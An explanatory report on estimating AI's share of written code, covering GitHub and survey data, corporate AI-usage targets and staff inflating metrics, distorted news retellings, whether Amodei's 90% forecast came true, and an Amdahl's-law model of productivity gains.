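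The totals are also changing so fast that an estimate from early 2026 soon goes out of date. Anthropic notes that GitHub recorded about one billion commits in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports GitHub's own figures, which show that the share of pull requests that began with an agent's first draft rose from 17% in March to more than 40% in September. The number of such requests grew about sixfold, to 110 million.

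These figures imply that other pull requests also increased, from around 90 million in March to as many as 165 million in September. People may have opened more of them, or some may have begun as agents' work that GitHub did not recognise. In August, the Mastodon user hrbrmstr (2026) relayed an analysis that grouped pull requests by vocabulary and found 45% of July's supposedly human ones in a group typical of coding agents. This is weak evidence that agents wrote the code, since they may have written only the descriptions of the changes.

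### Asking programmers

Surveys can cover private code and every kind of tool, but they depend on memory and on how respondents understand the question. The 42% average for 2025 comes from Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) and is based on 979 answers from October 2025. The same respondents put their share at 6% for 2023 and 19% for 2024, and expected 55% in 2026. For the earlier figures they had to think back as much as two years, and few programmers would have kept a record.

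Everyone in Sonar's sample had used AI at work during the previous year. If one programmer in five had used none, and the others matched Sonar's respondents, the average for all programmers would be 34%. An average of personal estimates also differs from the share of all code produced with AI. Suppose one programmer produces 9,000 lines, 90% of them with AI, and a colleague produces 1,000 lines, 10% of them with AI. The average of their answers is 50%, but they produced 8,200 of the 10,000 lines, or 82%, with AI.

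The JetBrains survey is much larger and more recent. Between May and July 2026, more than 15,000 professional programmers estimated how they had produced the previous month's code for work. On average, agents had fully generated about 47% of it, programmers had written 38% with some AI assistance, and they had written 27% without AI. These add up to 112% because respondents chose ranges and JetBrains used the middle of each range. For example, JetBrains would count a split of 85%, 10% and 5% as 90%, 10.5% and 10.5%, a total of 111%. Scaled to total 100%, the averages are roughly 42%, 34% and 24%.

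Sonar's category of code that AI "generated or significantly assisted" would include all of JetBrains' agent-written code and an unknown part of its assisted code. Using the scaled figures, the comparable share for mid-2026 is between 42% and 76%. That range includes the 55% that Sonar's respondents had predicted, but it is too wide to confirm the prediction.

Managers gave higher estimates. EconoTimes reports that in a survey for the software company New Relic, 67% of 200 US technology decision-makers said AI generated or significantly refactored between 51% and 75% of their organisations' weekly code. The respondents worked for larger companies that already used AI in software engineering, and many were presumably estimating AI's share of code that other people had produced.

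| Source | Period | What it counts | AI code share | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniotti and colleagues | End of 2024 | Public Python functions, United States | 29% | AI code without a label | Small edits, other languages, private code |
| METR | Early 2026 | GitHub commits by Claude Code | About 4% | One agent's signed work | Unsigned work, other tools, number of lines |
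| Robbes and colleagues | To April 2026 | Labelled commits in newer projects with signs of agents | Median near 30% | Signed work by many agents | Unsigned work, code completion |
| Sonar | 2025 | Programmers' estimates of their own code | 42% | Private code, any AI tool | Amount of code per person, programmers without AI |
| JetBrains | Mid-2026 | Programmers' estimates of their own code | 47% fully by agents | Private code, mixed authorship | Amount of code per person, errors of memory |

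Differences between groups of programmers also depend on the method and date. China had the lowest share of AI-written code among the six countries that Daniotti and colleagues studied in 2024. In the JetBrains survey, programmers in China, Japan and South Korea were about twice as likely as those in Europe to have agents generate more than 80% of their code. China may have caught up quickly, but its 2024 figure may also have been unrepresentative, because the classifier covered only GitHub and many Chinese programmers also use another platform, Gitee.

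None of these methods can test Anthropic's 80% figure, because that code is private. The JetBrains survey makes the figure more plausible. About 22% of all respondents said agents generated more than 80% of their code, as did 32% of those who mainly used Claude Code. Anthropic's engineers build that tool and can use it more freely than most customers, so they are very likely among its heaviest users.

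## Incentives and reporting that raise the figures

Anthropic's engineers have reasons to let Claude write code even where it saves them no time. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests that they may want to learn how to get the most out of AI, and that they test their employer's product by using it. Such use raises AI's share of the code without a matching gain in output. Companies also have commercial reasons to quote a high share, and some have made a high share a target for their staff. News reports often leave out the qualifications attached to the figures.

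### What a high share is worth to a company

Google, Microsoft and Anthropic sell AI coding tools, so reporting a high AI share in their own code also advertises those tools. Meta has had less to sell, but it has had to justify a great deal of spending. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 Zuckerberg announced an "AI engineer" that would contribute code to Meta's research and development, along with plans to invest $60 billion to $65 billion that year, compared with $38 billion to $40 billion in 2024. Meta planned to spend at least $130 billion in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*. Channel Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg Says AI Is Accelerating Software Development at Meta* reports that investors asked when the money would bring returns, and that Zuckerberg presented faster software development as an early return. Meta did not disclose how much development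 time AI had saved.

AI developers also need to raise money. Amodei made his 90% forecast in the same month that Anthropic raised $3.5 billion at a $61.5 billion valuation (Shibu, 2025, *‘I Do Have a Fair Amount of Concern.’*). Anthropic was preparing to go public when it published its 80% figure in June 2026, and Nolan (2026) put its value at almost $1 trillion. This timing is weak evidence of exaggeration, because AI companies raise money so often that many of their announcements will fall close to a funding round.

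Not all executives whose companies sell AI give high figures. IBM also sells AI software, but in the week of Amodei's forecast its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told an audience that AI might write 20 to 30% of code, "not 90%" (Fore, 2025, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*).

### Meta's targets

In March 2026, Business Insider described internal Meta documents that set goals for AI coding. Briefly's *Meta is pushing employees to use AI* reproduces the main sentences. In Meta's creation organisation, the goal for the first half of 2026 was for 65% of engineers to write more than 75% of their committed code using AI, including code that was never merged. Across the central product organisations, the goal was for agents to assist with 55% of code changes. Jacobs's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* dates that goal to the last quarter of 2025.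 A machine-learning organisation aimed for 50 to 80% AI-assisted code in February 2026, although a senior manager there wrote, "We are not tracking this via metrics."

The creation organisation could meet its goal with only about 49% of its code written using AI. That is the share (0.65 × 0.75) if all its engineers produce the same amount of code, 65% of them just pass the 75% mark, and the rest use no AI. Semafor's report that Meta was aiming for levels similar to Google's 75% therefore made the goal sound higher than it was, and also broader, since it covered only one organisation within Meta. Code written "using AI" also includes code that a person wrote with some help.

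Meta employees had reason to care about these goals. The company's head of personnel had told them that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026, and in January Meta introduced bonuses of 200% or more for the highest performers, according to Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*. Slashdot's *Tech Firms Aren't Just Encouraging Their Workers To Use AI*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, adds that Meta's review system could track how many lines an engineer wrote with AI assistance. Meta said that reviews rewarded results achieved with AI rather than usage alone, according to People Matters' *Meta sets AI coding targets, with some teams aiming for 75% usage*, but engineers who know that the company can count their AI-assisted lines may still want a high count.

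In a made-up example, an engineer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand and produce equal amounts of code. With an agent, including the time to check its work, six of them take half an hour each and the other four take an hour and a half. If the engineer uses the agent only where it saves time, the work takes seven hours and AI writes 60% of the code. To pass 75%, the engineer has to give the agent two more tasks, which raises AI's share to 80% and the total time to eight hours.

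The 80% in this example is accurate, because AI did write that much of the code. But the target changed how the engineer worked, and better counting cannot correct for that. The engineer may recover some of the lost hour later if they learn to use the agent well on harder tasks, which is one argument companies can make for setting targets.

### Evidence of gaming

Programmers have described inflating their numbers, although most of the accounts concern tokens, the units AI suppliers bill by. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, quotes an engineer at Microsoft, which tracked token use and the percentage of code written by AI. The engineer, who was fairly new and worried about job security, asked AI questions that the documentation already answered, had it prototype features nobody intended to build, and defaulted to the agent even when working by hand would have been much faster.

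Not all of these habits raise the share of code written by AI. Questions about documentation add no code. Discarded prototypes don't change the share of merged code, but they would raise a share that includes scripts and experimental code, such as the estimate by Anthropic's leaders. Using the agent by default raises even the share of merged code, if the agent's work is good enough to keep.

At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard of the 250 heaviest users of tokens. Munis reports that staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The employee took the leaderboard down in April 2026 after the press wrote about it. Engineers told Gergely that the people at the top produced throwaway work. One engineer speculated that Meta wanted the usage because records of programmers working with AI can help train its next coding model. Mann reports in *How Meta Plans to Close the Gap with Anthropic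 and OpenAI* that an executive later asked engineers to write at least one code change a week with Meta's own agent to help improve the company's models.

Meta's internal data also suggest that much of the additional code did not become new features. According to figures that Reuters obtained and The Next Web relayed, code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure rose 220% in a year, while changes that gave users new or improved features rose 36%. Infrastructure projects can take time to benefit users, so the gap does not measure waste.

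In September 2026 Meta dropped "usage of AI" as a criterion from its guidance for performance reviews, according to WIRED, though a spokesperson said the company had always judged people on their contributions. A memo to engineers ruled out using token counts or dashboards of AI adoption to judge their impact. 龙 reports in *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定* that the same memo put the share of code changes made with help from agents at 93% and called adoption "not the goal" in itself. Staff reached that share after months in which many of them believed their ratings depended on using AI. The figure could also include changes in which an agent wrote only a few lines.

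### Google's performance reviews

Google began counting AI use in some performance reviews after it had published its first figures on the share of its code generated by AI. In August 2025, a spokesperson denied that the company considered AI use in reviews, according to Entrepreneur's *Google Reportedly Told Its Staff to Use AI More*. By February 2026, Google was counting it in some software engineers' reviews for the first time, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Slashdot. People Matters' *Google increases pressure on employees to adopt AI* reports that the expectation to use AI then spread to some non-technical staff. A spokesperson said that managers had discretion to evaluate people on their use of AI, which suggests that practice varies between teams.

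Pichai therefore gave his 25% and 30% figures before this policy and his 75% figure after it. On the earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, Ashkenazi put the share of code written by agents at around 50%, according to People Matters. If that figure is comparable with the 75% of April 2026, the share rose by half within a few months, just as some reviews began to count AI use. Better models could also explain the rise, as could a difference in what the two figures cover, since Ashkenazi mentioned only agents.

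An anonymous Google employee also told 404 Media of pressure to "inflate counter factual metrics", meaning estimates of how long a project would have taken without AI. He said he could easily generate 100 tasks with AI, but finishing the job took as much time as ever. This is only one person's account, and Google replied that it encourages engineers to criticise its internal tools. Still, such estimates are easy to inflate because nobody did the same work without AI. In April 2026, Pichai claimed that agents and engineers had completed a code migration six times faster than engineers alone could have done a year earlier, a comparison that depends on this kind of estimate.

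### Qualifications lost in retelling

In March 2025 Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and, less confidently, that in twelve months "we may be" in a world where it wrote essentially all of it. Shibu's and Fore's articles both quote the "may be", but Shibu's summary and a photo caption in Fore's article omit it. Fore also applies the 90% to "all the code produced", although Amodei had not specified whose code he meant.

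Reporting similarly changed the wording of Zuckerberg's July 2025 letter about AI systems improving themselves. Live Science's *Meta AI takes first step to superintelligence* opens by attributing the observation to researchers at Meta and adds that the systems improved "without human input". The sentences it quotes from Zuckerberg do not include that claim, and the addition makes improvement in which people may have done most of the work sound close to recursive self-improvement.

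Headlines also overstated Anthropic's June 2026 report. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* described the company's codebase as Claude's own code, which suggests a model rewriting itself, but the codebase also contains the apps and internal tools that Anthropic's staff build. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* presented this as already under way, although Anthropic described it as a future possibility and the article itself reports the company's caution.

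| Original speaker or author | Original wording | Retelling | Source of retelling | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pichai, October 2024 | "more than a quarter of all new code" | "about a quarter of its code" | Jacobs | "New" is missing |
| Amodei, March 2025 | "may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all of the code" | "AI will write all code for software engineers within a year" | Shibu | A possibility became a firm forecast |
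| Zuckerberg, July 2025 | "we have begun to see glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves" | "improving themselves without human input" | Live Science | The retelling rules out human involvement |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | "more than 80% of the code we merge into Anthropic's codebase" | "80% of its own code" | The Next Web | The company's code became the model's |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | "We are not there yet" | "Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor" | HotHardware | A future possibility became a present fact |

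All five changes make AI seem more advanced or more certain to advance, but they were chosen to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it is. In several cases the accurate wording appears further down the same article, so readers who stop at the headline or summary are most likely to be misled.

Speakers sometimes cause the confusion. Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, interviewed Amodei later in 2025. Amodei said it was "absolutely true" that AI wrote 90% of the code within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of the company's code, Amodei narrowed the claim to "many teams". Journalists reported the first answer. Greenblatt thought the company-wide average was closer to 50%. He blamed Amodei rather than the journalists, because Amodei had not clearly corrected himself.

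### Checks on exaggeration

Executives can see records that outsiders cannot. The Microsoft engineer's account of internal dashboards suggests that at least some companies routinely measure AI's share of code, so an executive's figure may rest on better data than any outside estimate. American securities law also makes companies liable for false statements that matter to investors, including those on earnings calls, though it gives forecasts more protection if the company warns of the risks. This liability is a reason to trust Pichai's and Ashkenazi's figures more than a remark on a conference stage. It does less to discourage vague claims, because a percentage without a definition is hard to prove false.

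Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It also says that it does not reward people for the number of lines they write. If so, its engineers have less reason to pad their code than people who believe their ratings depend on a dashboard, although the motives Greenblatt described would remain.

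Forecasts with near deadlines deserve some credit too. Amodei's could be proved wrong within six months, while Scott's forecast for 2030 carried little risk of being proved wrong soon. Greenblatt worried that criticism like his own would discourage executives from making specific predictions, and he promised to praise those who made them. He asked for more forecasts covering the next three to twelve months, with clear rules for deciding whether they had come true. He wanted them to cover more meaningful things than a share of code, such as which software tasks AI could complete alone.

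In his Redwood Research article, Greenblatt proposed that Anthropic publish the share of code written by AI in a formal document, such as a system card, and explain exactly how it measured the share and what it included. A system card is the report a developer issues with a new model to describe its abilities, risks and tests. Greenblatt trusted precise claims in Anthropic's system cards because more mechanisms prevent falsehoods there than in an interview.

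Anthropic's June 2026 report, which is not a system card, partly explains how it measured the share of code written by AI. It gives a date, counts only merged code and explains in a footnote why the result differs from its leaders' estimate. For the method of a staff survey, it refers readers to the Claude Opus 4.7 system card. Even a precise definition would not remove the effect of targets on the share, so a company that wanted outsiders to interpret its figure correctly would also have to disclose whether its engineers had quotas for AI use or performance reviews that counted it.

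## Whether Anthropic's 90 percent forecast came true

Amodei made his forecast on 10 March 2025 at an event hosted by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute. He was answering a question about AI's effect on jobs. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said of a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" that "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote "essentially all of the code". The three-to-six-month period ran from 10 June to 10 September 2025, and the twelve months ended on 10 March 2026.

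He immediately added the caveat that the programmer "still needs to specify" what the software should do, make the overall design decisions, fit new code to code that others have written, and judge whether a design is secure. He expected AI to make people more productive as long as they still had to do these things. But he thought that eventually "all those little islands will get picked off by AI systems".

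### What Amodei left open

Amodei did not say whose code he meant. He introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which could refer to Anthropic's own experience. But he was discussing employment across the economy, and most listeners would take "the code" to mean code in general. His later defence also suggests the broader meaning. In October 2025 he said the forecast had come true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with, a restriction he would hardly have needed if the original forecast had been only about Anthropic.

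He also didn't specify which code counted or how to measure it. In February 2026 he described the forecast to Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, as being about lines of code. That settles the unit but not whether the lines have to be merged. The forecast could reasonably apply to all software, to the code Anthropic merges, or to all the useful code Anthropic produces, including single-use scripts.

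### All software

For software in general, AI's share of new code started far below 90%. Using a classifier, Daniotti and colleagues estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions on GitHub in the United States at the end of 2024, and less in the other countries they studied. To reach 90% by September 2025, the ratio of AI-written to human-written functions had to rise 22-fold, from about two for every five to nine for every one.

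Anthropic's 90 percent forecast was far too high. Sonar's respondents, all of whom used AI at work, estimated in October 2025 that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed that year. Soon after the deadline, the technology news site The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast, and Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20 to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but reporters reached the same conclusion. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* found that companies were using more AI-generated code, but without the industry-wide transformation Amodei had described.

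Four months after the deadline, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, judged the forecast "largely true" of Anthropic but wrong for code overall, and put AI's share at about 20 to 40% in most other businesses. He doesn't explain where the range comes from, but it matches what some large companies had reported, including Microsoft's 30% and, according to Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, a similar figure from Salesforce.

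The technology writer John Gruber was more generous. In Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), published on 13 March, three days after the twelve months ended, he wrote that he had marked the forecast in his calendar expecting to laugh at it. Instead, he thought AI might well have generated 90% or more of the lines of code written that day. Gruber offered no measurement, and his estimate included the many lines that agents write but nobody keeps. It could therefore be right even if AI's share of merged code was much lower.

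Agents fully generated about 42% of the code in the mid-2026 JetBrains survey, the broadest recent evidence on code that programmers produce for work. Including code that people wrote with some AI assistance brings the total to 76%, below the forecast 90%.

These averages count each programmer equally, but people who rely on agents probably produce more code than their colleagues. About 22% of the respondents said agents generated more than 80% of their code. If agents wrote 90% of this group's code, and each member produced eight times as much code as other programmers, agents would have written about 71% of all the respondents' code. Eightfold is the increase Anthropic reports for its own typical engineer since 2024. The total reaches 90% only if it also includes all the code that people wrote with AI's help, and if the heavy users wrote nothing unaided.

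For software in general, the forecast was false at its September 2025 deadline and probably still false in mid-2026. GitHub's figures for September 2026 give no reason to think it has come true since. Agents wrote the first draft of just over 40% of pull requests that month, although those pull requests may contain more code than average.

### Amodei's statements about Anthropic's code

When Amodei returned to the forecast, he talked mainly about Anthropic. In September 2025, as the deadline arrived, he said that "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic is written by Claude" (quoted in Greenblatt's Redwood Research article). Amodei thought people considered the forecast falsified because Anthropic had not fired 90% of its engineers. But only the top of his range met the forecast, which was a simpler reason to doubt it. Claude writes nine lines for every line from any other source at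 90%, but only 2.3 at 70%.

A month later, Amodei stopped giving a range. Speaking with Benioff at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference, he said the forecast was "absolutely true" at Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. He then narrowed the claim to "many teams" and added "not uniformly".

The Daily Star's headline, *AI writes 90% of company code at Anthropic, says CEO* (2025), omits this qualification. The article also reports that Amodei, discussing whether Anthropic now needed fewer engineers, suggested the opposite might be true. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* applied the figure to "most teams", a stronger claim than Amodei made.

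Claude can write 90% of the code on many teams and still write a much smaller share of the company's code. Suppose all teams produce the same amount of code, and Claude writes 90% of it on two in five teams and 25% on the rest. Claude then writes 51% of the company's code, though the forecast would seem to have come true judging by the leading teams alone.

### Greenblatt's estimate of 50 percent

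Later in October 2025, a little over seven months after the forecast, Greenblatt gave nearly the same average, estimating that AI wrote about 50% of the lines that Anthropic merged. He believed that a minority of teams had reached about 90%. If he also counted any code that was at all useful, including scripts that run once, he thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

He counted code as merged if it was in a codebase that other employees might use or that Anthropic might deploy. He excluded synthetic data (artificial material for training models) and code that models generate during their own training. He included code that nobody would have written without AI, as long as people at the company might write that kind of code.

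That last rule favors Amodei's forecast. In an internal survey from August 2025, quoted by a reader replying to the Redwood Research article, Anthropic's staff said they would not otherwise have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work. If the same were true of 27% of Claude's merged lines, leaving them out would lower a 50% share to 42%.

Greenblatt listed his sources: the March 2025 forecast, Amodei's September remark, the exchange with Benioff, a claim by an Anthropic employee and private discussions with other employees. The employee had said at the Curve conference that AI wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, a claim Greenblatt came to consider "straightforwardly false". None of the public statements contains a figure near 50%, so his estimate must rest largely on the private discussions. He did not say how many people he had talked to, which teams they worked on or whether any of them had seen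 measurements. He had also expected the forecast to fail, so he had some stake in the answer.

Anthropic's later figures nevertheless fit his estimate better than they fit Amodei's "absolutely true". In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code, which Anthropic presented as a more conservative figure than its leaders' 90%. If Claude had already been writing 90% of merged code in October 2025, its share would have had to fall over the next seven months, even as the models improved and engineers gave them longer tasks. A change in what Anthropic counted could explain this, but it seems more likely that the share was well below 90% in October and then rose.

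Greenblatt also estimated how much the miss should count against Amodei. A forecast of "three to six months" suggests a best guess of about four and a half months, and he took it to mean roughly a 65% chance of success within six, which left about 35% for the actual outcome. Someone who gave that outcome 70% would have assigned it twice the probability, an advantage that forecasters score as one bit because log₂(0.70 / 0.35) = 1. Greenblatt thought he would have beaten Amodei by slightly more than one bit. By this measure the error was modest, and even a well-calibrated forecaster will often make one like it. Greenblatt was more troubled by Amodei's claim that the forecast had come true.

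### Claims of 100 percent in 2026

In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that AI had written all of his code for more than two months. In the X post that Nolan quotes, Cherny also said that he no longer made even small edits by hand. He had submitted 22 pull requests the day before and 27 the day before that, all written by Claude. A pseudonymous OpenAI researcher known as Roon also said that AI wrote 100% of his code.

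Cherny also said that the figure across Anthropic was "pretty much 100%". A company spokesperson told Fortune that it was between 70% and 90%, and about 90% for Claude Code's own code. The spokesperson's range is more credible, since Cherny runs the Claude Code team and probably works mostly with people who use the tool constantly. Amodei had given the same range four months earlier, so the newer figure doesn't show whether the share had grown.

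Cherny's claim about his own work has held up. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code by hand'*, reported in June that Cherny had still not gone back to writing code after eight months. That dates the change to October 2025, so he passed 90% no later than about a month after Amodei's deadline. But one engineer's work isn't enough to show whether a forecast about "the code" came true, even if he is unusually productive.

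Kahn concludes that the forecast was largely true at Anthropic, but his argument has a similar weakness. He cites Claude Cowork, a file-management agent that Claude wrote almost entirely. According to Nolan, Cherny's team built Cowork in about a week and a half. An agent building a small new product doesn't have much old code to work around, while most of a company's engineers have to change systems that already exist.

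In February 2026 Amodei was more careful than he had been with Benioff. He told Patel that the forecast had come true "at least at some places", naming Anthropic and many people who used its models. He also said he had made the forecast eight or nine months earlier, but it was eleven months old. If the forecast only had to come true in some places, it was not very demanding, because a handful of enthusiastic startups could have fulfilled it.

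| Date | Who gave the figure | AI code share | Code covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Anthropic | Low single digits | Merged code | Anthropic |
| September 2025 | Amodei | "70, 80, 90%" | Code written at Anthropic | Redwood Research |
| October 2025 | Amodei | 90% | Code of "many teams" | Redwood Research |
| October 2025 | Greenblatt | About 50% | Merged lines | Redwood Research |
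| January 2026 | Cherny | "pretty much 100%" | Code across the company | Nolan |
| January 2026 | Anthropic spokesperson | 70% to 90% | Code across the company | Nolan |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | More than 80% | Lines merged to production | Anthropic |
| October 2026 | Headline on Anthropic's stock market filing | 90% | "Claude's code" | LeMagIT |

The last row comes from LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* ("90% of Claude's code is now written by Claude", 2026), a French report on Anthropic's IPO filing. "Claude's code" could mean all the code Anthropic merges or only the code behind its Claude products. The spokesperson had already said in January that AI wrote about 90% of the code for Claude Code, one of those products, so the headline may not describe an increase.

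### When Claude's share of Anthropic's code reached 90 percent

Amodei's forecast was almost certainly false for merged code when it fell due. How late it came true depends on two uncertain figures, Greenblatt's 50% for October 2025 and Anthropic's "more than 80%" for May 2026. A rise from 50% to 80% takes the ratio of Claude's merged lines to all other merged lines from one to four, which is two doublings in seven months, or one every three and a half months. Reaching 90% requires a ratio of nine, slightly more than one further doubling. At the same pace, Claude would have reached 90% in September 2026, a year after the deadline.

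If the true share in May was 85%, the same calculation gives July 2026, ten months after the deadline. Greenblatt had predicted in October that the forecast would take nine to fifteen months in total to come true, or until June 2026 at the latest, so he may have been slightly optimistic too. The calculation assumes steady growth, but the pace may have slowed once Claude was writing the easiest code.

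Anthropic counts the output of conventional code generators among the lines that Claude did not write, which lowers Claude's share. If generators produce 12% of all merged lines, Claude's share cannot exceed 88%, even if people stop writing code. Excluding those lines is fairer to the forecast, because Amodei was contrasting AI with human programmers. With them excluded, Claude may have reached 90% by May 2026, eight months after the deadline, or possibly sooner.

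The forecast was most accurate for all useful code at Anthropic, including throwaway scripts. Greenblatt thought that Claude's share of this code was probably above 70% in October 2025, and Anthropic's leaders have since put it at 90% or more. The forecast may have come true on time or a few months late, and no more than nine months late if the leaders' estimate was right by June 2026. Nobody has published a measurement, and making one would be hard because scripts that people run once and delete leave few records. Greenblatt also doubted that many listeners had understood Amodei to mean this code. People who talk about how much code an engineer has written usually mean code that the engineer's colleagues will keep using.

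### The twelve-month forecast and the programmer's remaining work

By 10 March 2026 AI was not writing essentially all of the code at Anthropic, let alone elsewhere. In January the company gave a range of 70% to 90%, and two months after the March date it still claimed only a little over 80% of merged code. Amodei had said only that this "may" happen, so the miss counts against him less than the 90% forecast does. AI did write essentially all of the code for Cherny and some of his colleagues. One Anthropic employee quoted in the company's June 2026 report had written no code for about five months.

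Amodei's caveat has been more accurate than his dates. In the August 2025 survey, Anthropic's staff said they used Claude in 60% of their work, but most could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of it. By June 2026 they were delegating more. Anthropic wrote that engineers still set the goal but no longer had to supply the method, and that Claude remained much worse than people at judging which goals to pursue. Claude was also taking over some of the tasks that Amodei had expected programmers to keep. An automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change for security flaws and other defects before anyone can merge it.

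He was also right that critics had read too much into the forecast. In the 2025 transcript, he does not say that companies would need 90% fewer engineers, and he says that AI would make programmers more productive while they still did parts of the job. He told Patel that 90% of lines was "a very weak criterion" and listed harder ones. The first was AI writing all the lines, followed by AI doing 90% of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, including setting up computing clusters, testing features and writing memos, and then AI doing every task that engineers have today. Demand for engineers would fall by 90% even later, because they could take on new, higher-level work.

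Amodei made a forecast about those harder criteria at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. According to Nolan, he said that the industry might be six to twelve months from AI doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. The twelve months end in January 2027. Anthropic's best evidence of progress is Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks, which rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. However, those results come from one company's engineers, and another copy of Claude judged them. Like the old forecast, the new one needs a clearer definition, because an engineer would still be needed if AI did "most" of the work but might not be if it did all of it.

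## From a share of code to a gain in speed

If AI writes 90% of a company's code, people write only a tenth of it, but that would make them ten times as fast only if they did nothing but write code. Programmers also find out what users need, read old code, track down faults, review colleagues' changes and sit in meetings, and a tool that only writes code saves none of that time. Computer designers call this limit Amdahl's law. However much one part of a process speeds up, the time the other parts take limits the overall gain.

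### Amdahl's law in a 40-hour week

Suppose a programmer spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and 28 hours on everything else. If an AI tool cuts the writing time by 30%, or 3.6 hours, the same work takes 36.4 hours. The speedup is the old time divided by the new, 40/36.4, or about 1.10. If the tool cuts the writing time by 90%, the work takes 29.2 hours and the speedup is about 1.37. A tool that wrote all the code instantly would still leave 28 hours of other work, for a speedup of about 1.43.

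These figures leave out the time that using the tool takes. The programmer has to describe the task, read what comes back and repair what is wrong. Let *c* be the share of working time that went into writing code before AI, *f* the share of that writing time AI removes, and *v* the added time for prompting, checking and repair, as a share of the original total. If the original total is 1, the new total is (1 − *c*) + *c*(1 − *f*) + *v*, which simplifies to 1 − *cf* + *v*. Therefore

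speedup = 1 / (1 − *cf* + *v*).

AI slows the work down when *v* is larger than *cf*. With *c* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.3, that happens when prompts, checks and repairs take more than 9% of the programmer's working week, or 43 minutes a day. With *f* = 0.9, they would have to take more than 27%.

| *c* | *f* | Speedup, *v* = 0 | Speedup, *v* = 0.05 | Speedup, *v* = 0.10 | Break-even *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
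| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.22 | 1.15 | 1.09 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.37 | 1.28 | 1.20 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.82 | 1.67 | 1.54 | 0.45 |

Checking time matters most when AI removes little of the writing. Two extra hours of checking a week (*v* = 0.05) cancel more than half of the gain in the top row, but only about a quarter of the gain when *f* is 0.9.

### Evidence on working time and checking

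The 30% for *c* is a reasonable assumption. *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* cites an analysis by the consulting firm Bain, which found that writing and testing code take roughly 25 to 35% of the software development lifecycle. The same article estimates that doubling the speed of that work would improve the whole lifecycle by 15 to 25%. The formula gives slightly less, 14 to 21%, even if checking takes no time.

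Bain's range covers the whole process, so a programmer whose colleagues handle the requirements and the release may spend more than a third of the week on code. The range also includes testing, so the share for writing alone is smaller. The value of *c* also depends on the tool, because a completion tool helps only while someone is writing, but an agent can also run tests and look for the cause of a crash. For an agent, *c* should include all the work it can take over, which may be well above 30% of the week.

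Evidence on *v* is mostly descriptive. Baolin and Harvey's *Balancing AI tensions* reports on 1,110 written comments from Google's software engineers about how AI had changed their work in mid-2025. The comments covered ten uses of AI, including writing code, testing and debugging, and engineers mentioned both faster work and time spent on checking for all ten. One engineer who felt somewhat more productive still wrote, "I spend more time babysitting the AI". The paper adds that AI can produce a prototype almost instantly, but that turning it into a dependable product can take more effort than building it by hand. In such a case *v* is larger than *cf*. Comments like these can't show how often that happens or how large *v* is on average.

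Part of *v* also falls on other people. An author who has an agent write a large change saves time, but a colleague has to read every line. If the author saves three hours and the reviewer loses two, the team gains only one hour, although the author would honestly report saving three.

### Why the code share is a poor substitute for *f*

A company's AI code share is not the same as *f* in the formula, because the share is a fraction of characters or lines, while *f* is a fraction of time. Suppose a programmer would need 100 minutes to write 100 lines by hand: 80 routine lines at half a minute each and 20 difficult lines at three minutes each. If AI writes the routine lines, its code share is 80%, but it removes only 40 of the 100 minutes, so *f* is 0.4. With *c* = 0.3 and no checking, the speedup is 1.14, whereas using the code share as *f* would give 1.32.

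AI's share of code can also understate the time it saves. A chatbot's explanation may save a programmer an hour of reading documentation without adding any code to AI's share. In Google's 2022 comparison, the percentage of time saved was about twice AI's share of new code.

AI also writes code that nobody would otherwise have written. That code raises AI's share of the code but saves no writing time, and it may take up time if somebody has to read it.

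### Google's estimate of 10 percent

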